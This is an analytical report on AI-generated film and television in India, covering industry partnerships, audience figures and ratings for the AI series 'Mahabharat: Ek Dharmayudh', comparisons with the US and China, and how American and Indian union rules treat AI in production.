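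Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies rent or buy, so it can benefit whichever studio or video model succeeds. It sponsored the New Delhi festival, hosted by invideo, where Abundantia and invideo announced their studio. An Nvidia executive promised cheaper computing there, but this needn't reduce the company's sales. For example, if the price of a clip halves and filmmakers generate three times as many, they spend 50% more.

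The partnerships show that large companies see India as a promising market for AI tools. They are weaker evidence that AI films make money, because Google and Microsoft can gain from a film even if its producer loses money.

### Public broadcasters and government

India's public broadcaster, Prasar Bharati, has been an early customer for AI productions. The "Mahabharat" it made with Collective premiered on its streaming service, WAVES, and later ran on its television network, Doordarshan. A public broadcaster can give an unusual programme a national audience without having to recoup the cost at the box office.

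The Press Information Bureau's *Frames of the Future* (2026) describes broader government support. The IndiaAI Mission is expanding access to computing power and datasets, and funds startups and advanced training. The government is also setting up "content creator labs" for animation, effects, games and comics in 15,000 schools and 500 colleges. A new national institute will provide research and specialist training in the same fields.

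Most of this is general support for technology and training. The bureau gives no figure for AI film funding and names no film made with the mission's computers. The school labs could matter more in the long run, but their first students will take years to reach the industry, and the software they learn on will have changed by then.

The government also has its own reasons to promote AI filmmaking. The bureau presents it as part of India's "digital growth story" and as a way for regional stories to reach new audiences. It says Indian studios already do effects and animation work for foreign clients at 40–60% lower cost than elsewhere. AI could threaten that business by automating the work, so training people to use it is partly a way to protect existing jobs.

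### India compared with the United States and China

Reuters wrote that Indian studios were using AI "at a scale unseen elsewhere", based on the range of activity it found and investment by several large companies. Its foreign examples are American and British, mainly the 2024 animated feature and a 2025 AI-enhanced version of "The Wizard of Oz". The Indian slates look unusually large compared with those isolated experiments.

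The gap is smaller for finished films. In early December 2026, Zack London's American science fiction film "Gods Don't Give Gifts" opened in Los Angeles, with a wider release planned for January. AI generated every image, and people supplied the voices and music, according to *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026). It reached cinemas before Collective's Hanuman film.

Like Subramaniam, London describes AI as a way to save money and let small teams make bigger films. But about 31 people made his film, and he says a full team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. If all 31 worked those hours throughout, that is about 97,000 hours, or more than 46 years of 40-hour weeks for one person. That much labour would cost far more in Los Angeles than in Bengaluru, which gives India an advantage that doesn't depend on better technology.

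Other American filmmakers are using AI within live-action films. The makers of "As Deep as the Grave" plan to release it in 2027 with an AI-generated performance by the late Val Kilmer, according to Hindustan Times' *Filmmakers aim to release Val Kilmer AI-generated performance next year* (2026). A count of AI-generated features would not include this film because it is AI-assisted.

India looks much less advanced next to China, a comparison Reuters doesn't make. The modern micro-drama business developed in China, and Chinese companies make several of the leading video models. China's state broadcaster showed "Qianqiu Shisong", an AI-generated animated series about classical poems, in February 2024, 20 months before "Mahabharat" began. Kuaishou, the company behind Kling, released an AI-generated fantasy micro-drama that July, so Microsoft's description of "Raftaar" as the world's first AI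 micro-drama seems wrong.

A proper comparison would count the AI-generated titles and hours each country released in the same year, using the same definition. Without that comparison, Reuters' phrase is plausible as a description of established film and television companies' ambitions, but unproven for AI production as a whole. It may well be false for micro-dramas, because China has a head start in both the format and the AI models.

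Dominic Lees thought India's ambitions were on a different level from those of American and British studios, but he predicted a shift to India only if its filmmakers could deliver. Eight months later, Collective has delivered a long television series, but its Hanuman film is late and the Zee5 titles have yet to appear. If the films arrive, the shift will be mainly in where people make them, because Indian studios will still rely largely on American chips and cloud services and on American and Chinese video models.

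## What audiences watched and how they rated it

"Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh" is the only AI-generated Indian title with much public audience data. Millions of people tried the series, and most of those who rated it on IMDb gave it the lowest possible score.

### Views, reach and people

JioHotstar counted more than 6.5 million video views on the show's first day, 25 October 2025, and a reach 2.1 times the platform's average. The platform called this its biggest opening day for a long-running show, according to Advanced Television's *India* (2025). Moniz reported in the Financial Express that views had reached 26.5 million by 10 November.

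A view generally means that someone started a video. JioHotstar doesn't seem to have disclosed how long someone must watch to count as a view, so a viewer who starts five episodes and finishes none may add five views to the total. Reach is closer to a count of people, or at least accounts, because it includes each only once. But JioHotstar didn't explain what its average covers. If it covers the whole library, including old films and serials, a heavily advertised new show should easily beat it.

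The opening-day record may cover only a short period. JioHotstar was less than a year old at the time, having been formed in a 2025 merger of two older services, according to C21Media's *Indian entertainment giant JioStar names its first senior VP for generative AI*. exchange4media wrote that the audience was "loving the format" but offered only JioHotstar's figures as evidence. Those figures show curiosity, which was likely to be high for a famous story made in a new way.

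The best independent estimate of viewership comes from Ormax Media's *The India OTT Watchlist* (2026), which ranks the series 44th for January to June 2026, with 7.9 million viewers. Ormax counts people who watched a title for at least 30 minutes, and counts each person only once. It surveys more than 3,000 people a week and scales up the results to India's whole streaming audience.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
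|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million | Video views | First day | JioHotstar |
| 26.5 million | Video views | First two weeks or so | JioHotstar |
| 7.9 million | People who watched at least 30 minutes | January to June 2026 | Ormax Media |

The Ormax ranking is imprecise. If India has about 600 million streaming viewers, 7.9 million is 1.3% of them, which would be roughly 40 people in a sample of 3,000. Chance alone could easily change a number that small by 30% in a single week. Combining many weeks reduces the error, but the titles in 43rd and 45th place are only 0.1 million viewers away, so the exact rank is unreliable.

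The sixth season of "The Legend of Hanuman", a mythological animated series on the same service, had 16.2 million viewers in 2025, according to Ormax Media's *Top 50 Streaming Originals in India*. That is about twice the AI series' audience on the same 30-minute measure. An established show has an advantage over a new one, but the AI series' smaller audience is hard to attribute to animation or mythology, because "The Legend of Hanuman" has both.

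"Mahabharat" isn't on Ormax's 2025 list, where the 50th-place title had 8.3 million viewers. If Ormax considered it, the series had more than three views in 2025 for every person who watched for half an hour, so either some people watched several episodes or many stopped early. But Ormax may have excluded the series because it also aired on television or because most of its run fell in 2026.

A modest audience can be enough for a cheap series. If Regulapati is right that AI cuts costs to one-fifth, the series costs the same per viewer with 7.9 million viewers as a conventional version would with 39.5 million. Only two titles on Ormax's 2026 list had more than 39.5 million viewers, and both were cricket tournaments.

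### Later viewing and the 50 million claim

In April 2026, JioStar told Reuters that the series had at least 26.5 million views, The Business Standard reported. That was the total from early November, so it was still correct as a minimum but didn't show how many views the series had gained since.

The listing site Mewayz, which isn't very reliable, lists 27 episodes released between 25 October and 11 April, far fewer than the 100 JioStar announced. If its list is right, only a handful were available when the total reached 26.5 million.

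Viewing probably slowed a lot. After the first day, the series gained about 20 million views in roughly 15 days, or 1.3 million a day. At that rate, it would have had more than 200 million by April. Even a tenth of that rate would have brought the total to about 46 million, which JioStar would have had good reason to publicise.

But people were still watching. The 7.9 million viewers in the Ormax list are probably people who watched the AI series during the first half of 2026, including latecomers who started with the first episode. The Hollywood Reporter India's *'India’s Got Latent', 'Dhurandhar', 'Made in India* (2026) describes the list as covering titles launched in those six months, but that can't be right, because the list also includes "Taarak Mehta Ka Ooltah Chashmah", a sitcom that began in 2008.

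A claim that the AI series reached 50 million viewers appears to have no basis. JioStar announced an audience of that size in June 2026, but it was for the live-action film "Dhurandhar The Revenge" (*Dhurandhar The Revenge Becomes The Biggest-Ever Digital Launch*, 2026). Ormax projected that 27.8 million people would watch that film on two services over its whole streaming life. JioStar's count for one weekend on one service was 1.8 times as high, probably because it included people who watched for much less than half an hour. Any JioStar figure of 50 million for the AI series would need a similar discount.

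JioStar can see exactly when viewers stop watching, and it has chosen to make more AI programmes. It plans shows and films written, animated, voiced and edited with AI, and wants to recruit about 80 specialists, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Business Today (2026). JioStar confirmed that it would hire AI staff and make more AI content. It has also ordered a second season of "Mahabharat" and appointed Stephan Bugaj, who once worked at Pixar, to lead generative AI. These decisions are better evidence than a press release that "Mahabharat" did well enough for its cost. But the company may also be investing because it expects later AI shows to be better, whatever it thinks of this one.

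### Television ratings and the 1988 serial

There seem to be no public television ratings for the Star Plus broadcasts and no public completion rate (the share of people who finish an episode or season they start). A completion rate would help separate people who enjoyed the series from those who watched only the first five minutes out of curiosity.

The channel was much more open about the ratings of its live-action "Mahabharat" in 2013. According to Disney Star, it opened with 8.4 million viewers and averaged 6.4 million in its launch week, more than double the 3 million for the previous show in the slot. These figures average the audience over the length of the programme, so they are harder to achieve than the same number of views. Broadcasters like to announce good ratings, so Star Plus's silence about the AI version's ratings suggests, but doesn't prove, that they were unremarkable.

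Reuters compared the AI series with an earlier television "Mahabharat", which drew 200 million viewers between 1988 and 1990. Subramaniam grew up watching the old serial every Sunday and wanted to give today's generation "a similar touchstone", according to The Hitavada's *AI-reimagined Mahabharat to debut on Prasar Bharti’s WAVES OTT* (2025).

The AI series hasn't come close to the 1988 serial's audience, but the comparison is unfair, partly because the old figure counts people while the new one counts views. Most Indian viewers in 1988 also had only the state broadcaster, Doordarshan, to watch, and neighbours often shared a television set. No drama could repeat that success now, whether or not it used AI. The 1988 serial reached nearly a quarter of the population, while even the cricket T20 World Cup, which tops Ormax's 2026 list with 246 million viewers, reached only about 17% of today's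 larger population by streaming.

### Which "Mahabharat"?

At least three AI productions of the Mahabharata carry Collective's name, and reports sometimes mix them up. JioHotstar and Star Plus carried "Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh". The public broadcaster, Prasar Bharati, offered its version on WAVES from 25 October 2025 and on Doordarshan from 2 November, exchange4media reported. The third is a micro-drama with three- to four-minute episodes that Collective made with the devotional brand Pujashree, according to BuzzInContent's *Collective Media Network launches Historyverse with AI-powered Mahabharata microdrama*.

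Collective made both the Prasar Bharati and JioStar versions, which have the same subject and streaming launch date. It would make sense for Collective to reuse characters and battle scenes it had already paid for. But the Press Information Bureau describes a collaboration between Prasar Bharati and Collective without mentioning JioStar, and exchange4media discusses the two versions separately. The versions are probably closely related, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the episodes.

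WAVES and Doordarshan don't appear to have released viewing figures. JioHotstar's 26.5 million views presumably exclude their audiences, so the total audience for AI versions of the epic could be considerably larger.

The micro-drama may also explain why C21Media describes the JioHotstar series as hundreds of episodes a few minutes long, which sounds more like the Pujashree production. Ormax excludes micro-dramas from its rankings but lists "Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh" as a web series, so it evidently treats the JioHotstar version as a long-form show.

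### A score of 1.4 out of 10

The series had an IMDb rating of 1.4 in April 2026. Votes run from 1 to 10, so a simple average of 1.4 means at least 60% of voters chose 1. If everyone else chose 10, about 96% must have chosen 1. These limits are approximate because IMDb weights its votes, but the voters clearly agreed to an unusual degree.

Those voters are not a random sample of the audience. People who feel strongly about a series are more likely to vote than people who found it mildly entertaining. Registered users can vote without proving that they watched anything, and campaigns can push a score up or down. A score can also be based on very few votes. Mewayz gives the same series 5.0 out of 10, based on one vote.

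Some of the hostility came from people who objected to the idea of the series rather than the episodes. C21Media reported that one of the top comments on the official trailer, with more than 2,600 likes, read "We Don't Want Fully AI Based Films…Especially Mahabharat…". Someone with that view may give the series a 1 however good it looks. Many critics objected specifically to using AI for stories that express Hindu beliefs.

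Other complaints were about the work itself. IMDb reviewers criticised the lip-sync, found some sequences poor in quality, and said that unnatural styling made scenes feel inauthentic. These complaints are more useful than the score because anyone can check them against the episodes. Better models and more careful staff can also fix faults like poor lip-sync, but they can't satisfy a viewer who thinks a machine shouldn't depict Krishna at all.

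JioStar's Alok Jain told Reuters that the response was "a mix of appreciation and healthy debate", as one would expect for an ambitious creative step. His description is much more favorable than the rating of 1.4 out of 10. But Jain may have seen surveys or viewing data that the company hasn't published, and satisfied viewers may have posted less online.

Subramaniam answered critics of AI filmmaking, including Anurag Kashyap, by asking how it differed from animation. He told The Hollywood Reporter India that AI would never replace the experience of Shah Rukh Khan opening his arms. The comparison reasonably defends films without actors on screen, and "Mahavatar Narsimha" shows that Indian audiences will pay for them. But it doesn't address a complaint about bad lip-sync, which viewers would also dislike in an animated film.

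Jonathan Taplin, an American writer and producer, objects more broadly. He told Reuters that using AI to create entire feature films was "an affront to the whole history of cinema" and would fill screens with "formula slop". Ticket sales can't refute the first claim, which is a judgement about art. His prediction of "formula slop" is somewhat plausible, because video models are trained on existing images and a studio that can make shows cheaply has less reason to reject a weak script. The Press Information Bureau, which is generally enthusiastic about AI in film, also warns that stories shaped only by algorithms trained on past hits could become predictable and "emotionally thin".

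However, film industries produced plenty of formulaic work before AI. Writers and directors still choose the stories at Collective, so they can take risks if the company lets them. Collective's announced titles support Taplin's argument more than its technology does, since most retell famous stories about gods and kings. If AI also makes unusual films affordable, whether anyone finances them will test that argument.

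### Other AI films, and what viewers think of them

No Indian AI-generated feature seems to have a reliable box-office total yet, and there is no public audience estimate like Ormax's for Dashverse's micro-drama "Raftaar". The commercial case for AI features in Indian cinemas therefore still depends on forecasts.

SantaBanta's *Mimoh Chakraborty Fires Back at 'AI Slop' Critics* (2026) called "Haunted 3D", a horror film that apparently used AI for only some of its work, a box-office triumph while the actor Mimoh Chakraborty was defending it from online attacks. This is weak evidence because SantaBanta is an entertainment site with an excitable tone. Still, "Raanjhanaa" had a similar result: its AI-altered version sold a larger share of its seats than the average film despite a backlash. People who complain online and people who buy tickets may be largely different groups.

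China offers the closest test of a fully AI-generated film in cinemas. "Sanxingdui: Future Memories" opened on 23 October 2026, after nearly 100 people had worked on it for more than two years, according to *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Four days later, *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that it had cost about $1.5 million and taken in only around $180,000.

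Even at one-fifth of its $1.5 million budget, the film would have cost $300,000, well above those early takings, and cinemas keep a share of every ticket. *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026) contrasts it with an animated film that cost $200 and became a hit in China. One flop is weak evidence of Indian demand, especially when the film isn't a Hindu mythological, but it does show that novelty alone isn't enough to fill a cinema.

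No published survey or experiment seems to have measured what a representative group of Indians thought of an AI-generated title after watching it. The YouGov poll that Duke University cites measured opinions about AI in general, and people don't always act on such opinions.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could show the same AI-generated scene to two random groups of viewers and tell only one group how it was made. If the informed group rated it much lower, the label would be the main problem. If both groups disliked the scene, the studio would need to improve the pictures, acting or script. JioStar has enough viewers to run this test, and the result would matter a great deal for its new slate.

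### "Hanuman Ansh" and the ₹2 crore alternative

The most profitable devotional film of 2026 relative to its cost was "Hanuman Ansh", not an AI epic. It follows a young man who searches for God after his mother's death, and is based on the life of Neem Karoli Baba, a holy man who died in 1973. The film cost ₹2 crore and had no major stars. Shobhinaw Satya played the lead, according to The Pioneer's *'Hanuman Ansh' earns Rs 227 crore at box office* (2026).

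The film was made with actors and cameras, not generated by AI. The Pioneer's *Hanuman Ansh Outruns Toxic at the Box Office* (2026) says the makers shot the whole project on that budget and praises Satya's performance. The makers could have used an AI tool for a small job such as cleaning up sound, but reports on the film don't seem to mention AI.

*Hanuman Ansh* opened on 250 screens on 7 August and took ₹10 lakh that day, or about 25 tickets per screen at 2025's average ticket price. *Hanuman Ansh Box Office Collection* (Iqbal, 2026) reported that the film had no pre-release promotion and took only ₹1.48 crore in its first two weeks. It then took ₹10.4 crore in the third week and ₹6.25 crore on the fourth Friday alone, more than 60 times its opening-day total. Viewers had recommended the film to one another, and it eventually reached around 2,000 screens.

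*Hanuman Ansh* had grossed over ₹350 crore worldwide by 22 September, 175 times its budget, making it the third-highest-grossing Indian film of the year so far, according to Hindustan Times' *Hanuman Ansh mints ₹350 crore at worldwide box office* (2026). Four days later, SantaBanta's *Spiritual Biopic 'Hanuman Ansh' Inching Closer to Rs 400 Crore Worldwide Club!* (2026) put the total at ₹381 crore. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Hanuman Ansh* (2026) reported that the cinema run had ended by late October, after 80 days. These totals are trade estimates of gross, not profit. If the producers and distributors kept 40% of ₹350 crore, they would have received ₹140 crore, or 70 times the budget, before paying for distribution and marketing.

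The film supports Collective's argument that demand for religious stories is strong, but it weakens another part of the argument because viewers didn't need flying gods or huge armies. A producer can meet some of that demand with a modest live-action film for a tenth of the ₹20 crore that Abundantia and invideo have on average for each of their AI films. An AI epic still makes sense when the story needs a war, but its producer has much more money to recover.

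"Hanuman Ansh" also can't be treated as a typical low-budget film, because newspapers don't write about most of the small films that fail. It too had not earned back its budget after two weeks. A ₹20 crore AI film that took the same ₹1.48 crore in two weeks would have recovered at most about 7% of its cost, and cinemas would have had little reason to keep it for a third week unless its few viewers were recommending it.

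## Union rules on AI in the United States and India

Reuters gave union contracts as one reason Hollywood has used AI more cautiously than India. The four main American film unions are SAG-AFTRA for actors, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) for screenwriters, the Directors Guild of America (DGA) for directors and their teams, and IATSE for most of the crew, including editors, camera operators and set builders. They bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the big studios and streaming services.

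The contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so they don't restrict an Indian studio making a series in Bengaluru. Even for Americans, they provide limited coverage abroad. In 2026 the DGA tried to extend its coverage of directors who work overseas, but *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reported that the only firm result was further meetings.

An American studio could have made most of "Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh" under the contracts, though it would have had to consult and pay more people.

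### From the 2023 strikes to the 2026 contracts

The DGA negotiated the first union deal on AI in 2023, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. Writers and actors went on strike that year, partly over AI, and the two strikes shut down the industry for a combined 191 days.

All three unions won rules on AI. According to the DGA's summary (2023), employers had to consult the director before using generative AI in a film's creative elements, and couldn't assign members' duties to AI. The WGA established that AI can't be a writer. SAG-AFTRA's rules covered digital replicas, which are computer-made likenesses of real performers, and synthetic performers, which don't resemble any particular person. Its contract ran from 9 November 2023 to 30 June 2026, according to SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023).

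Members of the three unions approved new four-year contracts in 2026. The WGA (2026) announced in April that its members had voted 4,282 to 456 in favour. Screen Daily reported 91.4% support among SAG-AFTRA members, and the DGA (2026) reported an "overwhelming" vote in June. The new contracts largely keep the 2023 AI rules and add to them.

IATSE's AI rules are in a 2024 contract that runs until 2027. The union did not take part in the 2026 round of negotiations, so those rules still apply to film crews.

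### Copying a real actor

American studios need an actor's informed consent to digitally alter a performance or create a replica, Reuters reported, but the rule has exceptions. A producer can alter a performance without asking again if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded", according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

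Under the old wording, a producer could rewrite a scene after the actor had finished performing it and then argue that the new version was "scripted". Since July 2026, a script counts only if the actor received it by the last day of performing the scene. If an actress plays Gandhari tying on her blindfold, for example, the producer may use AI to tidy up her hand movements, but needs her consent to show her tearing the blindfold off in a scene written a month later.

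Studios used to scan actors to copy them, but software can now build a replica from ordinary footage of the film. The 2026 contract also makes clear that such a replica gets the same protection as one made from a scan. If the studio uses a replica that the actor or someone else made earlier, it must pay at least a performer's day rate plus residuals, the payments actors receive when a title is shown again. Under the 2023 contract, the fee was open to negotiation.

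The 2023 contract left a bigger gap on dubbing, because it let producers use a replica to make an actor speak another language without the actor's consent. The new contract requires consent, but only for productions that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027. The producers of a Hollywood film that starts shooting in June 2027 can therefore still use AI to make its star speak Hindi without the star's consent. American actors had little contractual protection against such dubbing when Yash Raj released its visually dubbed "War 2" in 2025.

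Even the new rule protects only the actor on screen. If a star lets software clone her voice for the Hindi version, the dubbing artist who would have spoken her lines has no say.

Another change protects the union's ability to strike. Producers now can't use a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio with good replicas of its cast could carry on filming without the actors.

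### Inventing an actor

SAG-AFTRA's contract calls an invented performer a "Synthetic". The Association of Talent Agents' summary gives a definition with several conditions, and a character has to meet all of them:

- The producer made it with generative AI and hired no human performer for the role.
- The producer intended it to look like a real performer, and it does.
- Viewers can't recognise it as any identifiable performer.
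- No human provides its voice.

The last condition makes the definition much narrower. SAG-AFTRA's member bulletin *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) confirms that a digital character voiced by a live performer isn't a synthetic performer. A studio can therefore invent a photorealistic princess and avoid these rules by hiring an actress to voice her.

Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract, a studio that wanted to use a Synthetic had to notify the union and bargain. In the 2026 contract, producers also agree that they don't intend to put a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that it offers more than a digital replica of a real actor could, which is difficult because the two can do much the same things. For example, a studio might say that a stunt is too dangerous for a person. In TheWrap's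 *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the union would then ask why the studio couldn't use a replica of a member, who would be paid.

Nobody has defined "significant additional value". A studio could argue that a cheap AI-generated cast makes an otherwise unaffordable epic possible, which is close to Collective's case for AI. The union could answer that this benefits the studio's finances, not the film. An arbitrator would have to decide, and might award the union more than a human actor would have earned in the role. If damages could never exceed the actor's wage, breaking the rule would cost a studio no more than hiring the actor.

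The union had been expected to ask for a simpler measure, the so-called Tilly Tax, named after the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a human actor would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

With a payment, producers would have known the price. Under the rule they accepted, they face negotiation and possible arbitration, which Crabtree-Ireland expects to take about a month, with an uncertain result. He regards the uncertainty as a deterrent. That is plausible for a studio that has already booked actors and soundstages, but a production with no shoot could generate its palaces with AI while it waited.

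### Writers, directors and crews

The WGA's rules concern pay and credit more than the technology. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated in November, explains that a company that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must treat that person as its first writer and can't pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The company must also disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. It can't require writers to use AI, but they may choose to if the company agrees.

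The law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* noted that the 2023 terms, which remain in force, still allow a company to start with an AI draft. But the draft saves little money if the writer gets the full fee.

In 2026 the WGA won a requirement that companies notify it when they license scripts, or the films made from them, to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, according to the WGA (2026). SAG-AFTRA and the DGA won similar terms. None of these terms guarantees members a share of the money. The AMPTP refused revenue sharing, arguing that studios hadn't yet worked out how to earn a steady income from such licences. Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI, for example, had recently collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora.

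SAG-AFTRA's version of the clause covers only paid licences to outside companies for AI systems open to the public, so a studio that trained a private model on its own films would apparently have nothing to report.

Under the 2023 rule, a studio had to consult the director about AI but could ignore the advice. The DGA (2026) announced that directors would now control AI-generated footage. While negotiating to hire a director, studios must also disclose how they plan to use AI, TheWrap reported. *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (DGA, 2026), the guild's guide for television directors, states the principle as "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer.

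IATSE's rules are the weakest of the four. Its *2024-2027 IA Basic Agreement* lets a producer require crew members to use any AI system, whereas a writer can refuse to use AI. Crew members can ask for a consultation if the schedule allows. They keep their union pay and conditions while they work with AI, and the producer has to cover their legal costs if someone sues over the output, unless the crew member broke company policy or was grossly negligent.

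The main job protection is narrow. A producer can't require employees to provide prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". For example, a studio can't make one set decorator write prompts that let it dismiss another. If a studio breaks this rule, an arbitrator can award money but cannot prohibit or restrict the AI system.

IATSE can demand bargaining over how AI affects its members. Some of its local contracts already had clauses on technological change, and the 2024 deal extended these to AI across the West Coast studio locals. The deal also promised retraining and quarterly meetings with each company, where up to eight union representatives can hear about new AI tools after signing confidentiality agreements. The meetings give the union some warning, but the agreements make it hard to pass on what it learns to the people whose jobs are at risk.

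### "Mahabharat" under American rules

The table treats "Mahabharat" as if an AMPTP studio had made it in late 2026 under the main film and television contracts. The studio might argue that a series made without cameras is animation, for which SAG-AFTRA and IATSE's animation branch have separate agreements.

| Part of the production | What the American studio must do | Can it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
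| AI draft that a writer revises | Disclose the draft and pay the reviser as first writer | Yes |
| Direction | Hire a human director, disclose its AI plans and give the director control of AI footage | Yes |
| Motion capture | Hire and pay the performer, and get consent for any replica | Yes |
| Invented face, human voice | Hire and pay the voice actor | Yes |
| Invented human face, AI voice | Notify SAG-AFTRA, bargain and show "significant additional value" | Perhaps |
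| A real actor's face or voice | Get consent and pay | If the actor agrees |
| Generated palaces, costumes and effects | Bargain over the effect on crew jobs if IATSE asks | Yes |

The writing process would need few changes under WGA rules. Subramaniam says that people wrote Collective's series. An American studio could hire WGA writers to adapt the same ancient story, but it couldn't require them to use a chatbot.

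The director's rights would affect daily work more. An AI studio can have several teams generate different scenes of an episode at once, but the DGA doesn't let employers schedule two shooting units so that the director can't be present at both. It is unclear whether two groups of prompt writers count as shooting units, although the phrase "footage is footage" suggests that the guild would say they do.

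All notes to the cast and crew must also come from the director. If an editor wants a new angle on Gandhari's blindfold, the director who completed the original scenes has the right to direct the extra shot, if available. Collective's advantage of being able to generate a missing shot the same afternoon would then depend on the director's schedule.

Gandhari's face would be legal if it resembled no real performer. Under SAG-AFTRA's bulletin, if an operator types a star's name and asks for her eyes, and viewers can recognise the result, the studio must get that star's consent and bargain with her. This requirement doesn't apply to a face that an artist designed from scratch.

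Whether the rules on Synthetics apply depends on the characters' voices. It isn't clear whether human actors voiced all the characters in Collective's series. If they did, none of those characters would be a Synthetic, however artificial they look. If Gandhari had an AI voice, the studio might still argue that it had hired the actor in the motion-capture suit for the role. SAG-AFTRA could reply that someone who supplies gestures for a dozen characters hasn't been hired to play Gandhari. The question will remain open until an arbitrator hears a similar case.

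The new test may not cover some of the gods, because producers accepted it only for human roles that a human would otherwise play. Hanuman, a monkey god, is probably not a human role. Krishna is harder to classify because he is a god in human form, and Indian actors have played him for decades. It is also unclear whether a distant soldier in a generated army has a "role".

Using AI to generate palaces, costumes and battlefields would face the fewest obstacles. IATSE's AI rules don't require a studio to build a set that it can generate, and most of AI's savings come from this kind of production spending. In the earlier invented example, AI cut the cost of a ₹100 crore film to ₹33 crore. If the producer kept the ₹15 crore cast budget instead of cutting it to ₹3 crore, the film would cost ₹45 crore, a saving of 55% instead of 67%.

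American contracts would therefore reduce the savings without removing them. They wouldn't explain a complete absence of AI-generated series in the United States.

### What American companies have made

Few American productions test the rules. The 2024 animated feature and the 2025 version of "The Wizard of Oz" that Reuters mentions came before the 2026 contracts. The film "Gods Don't Give Gifts" uses AI images throughout but human voices, so its characters wouldn't be Synthetics even if SAG-AFTRA's contract applied. Val Kilmer's posthumous performance in "As Deep as the Grave" copies a real actor, so it is a digital replica.

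Studios have other reasons for caution. IATSE's contract lets a producer reject AI output that could weaken the copyright in a film, which suggests that studios worry that they may not own what they generate. They also employ stars and directors whom they don't want to offend. The contracts probably reinforce this caution, but TheWrap's account of the negotiations suggests that studios had no synthetic performers ready to use anyway.

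Micro-dramas, the kind of phone serial Dashverse makes in India, could be an easier place to experiment. For now, if an AMPTP company makes one, pay is negotiable and many of the usual SAG-AFTRA terms don't apply. The union can ask for talks once a company produces them on more than an experimental basis. If the talks fail, it can publish recommendations for performers negotiating on their own.

### How Indian film workers organise

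India has many film unions, divided by region and craft. In Mumbai, the Federation of Western India Cine Employees brings together unions of technicians and other workers. The Cine and TV Artistes' Association represents actors, and the Screenwriters Association represents writers. Chennai, Hyderabad and Kerala have their own federations.

Some Indian film workers bargain collectively. The Mumbai federation has negotiated pay and working hours with producers' associations. In August 2025, the month Collective announced its Hanuman film, Telugu film workers stopped shoots for more than two weeks over pay and won a phased rise. Organised crews have leverage over producers, at least on films that need crews.

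Strikes put less pressure on studios that generate films with AI. A strike by lighting technicians can stop a conventional shoot within hours, but it does not affect a studio that generates its lighting on rented computers. Workers would need an agreement on AI before much production moves to such studios, and it is unclear whether any of these federations has won one. The Screenwriters Association has campaigned for years for a minimum basic contract with producers. American writers already had such a contract when generative AI arrived, so they could add AI rules to it.

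Voice artists began organising around AI early. On 24 August 2023, the Association of Voice Artistes held a conference in Mumbai with producers, dubbing coordinators and sound engineers. The participants concluded that AI would not go away and had to be taken seriously, and agreed to take steps to protect the industry, according to Film Information's *Voice Artistes Discuss AI Repercussions* (2023).

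The Hollywood Reporter India's *Artificial Intelligence Is Replacing Voice Artists in India* reported that the association has since issued circulars and held forums on how to survive and demand fair wages. This advice can help artists refuse a bad contract, but it doesn't bind producers as an American union contract does, and an artist who refuses may lose the job to someone who accepts.

The number of freelancers makes bargaining harder in India. About 20,000 people there work in dubbing and voiceover, an industry The Hollywood Reporter India calls informal. They work in many languages for many small studios. A producer who can't agree on terms in one city can often record in another. American actors bargain with a single group that represents nearly all the large studios.

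### Lost and new work

The clearest reports of lost work in India come from voice artists. The Hollywood Reporter India found that their jobs had begun to disappear, and that some artists could discover their voice in a film they had never worked on. It gave no figure for jobs lost, and there seems to be no reliable count of artists who have left the trade.

Artists would feel a modest decline in work, but producers would hardly notice the saving. Suppose each of the 20,000 artists works 100 days a year at the average rate of ₹3,000 a day, and AI takes a tenth of those days. Each artist would lose ₹30,000 a year. Together they would lose ₹60 crore, which is less than half a percent of India's 2025 box office. In practice, the losses would be uneven. A well-known voice artist might earn extra by licensing a voice clone, while someone who records small parts and crowd voices could lose most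 of their work.

Effects staff face a similar risk, though the evidence consists mostly of predictions. AI is best at repetitive jobs, such as cutting actors out of a shot frame by frame, which beginners often do to learn the trade. An effects company may keep its senior artists busy with more ambitious films and still hire fewer trainees. Total employment could then look healthy for several years while the supply of experienced artists shrinks.

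AI production could increase or reduce work for screenwriters. Collective's slates create work for writers on series that no broadcaster would have financed in live action. But Subramaniam told The Hollywood Reporter India that mid-tier films would "go away into oblivion" and that technology would largely replace them. Many writers and lesser-known actors depend on those films. If he is right, the new mythologicals would have to employ many writers to make up for the lost work.

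AI also creates jobs for engineers, prompt writers and motion-capture performers. Collective's studio employs well over 100 people, and JioStar wants to recruit about 80 AI specialists. But these jobs rarely suit the people whose work AI removes. For example, a carpenter who built palace sets in Film City can't easily become a machine-learning engineer in Bengaluru.

American unions have tried to address the threat of job losses from AI through training. The DGA's new contract includes an employer-funded AI skills programme that should start by the end of 2026. IATSE's contract provides for courses in using AI and in moving to another craft. Training helps members compete for the remaining jobs but can't guarantee that there will be enough of them.

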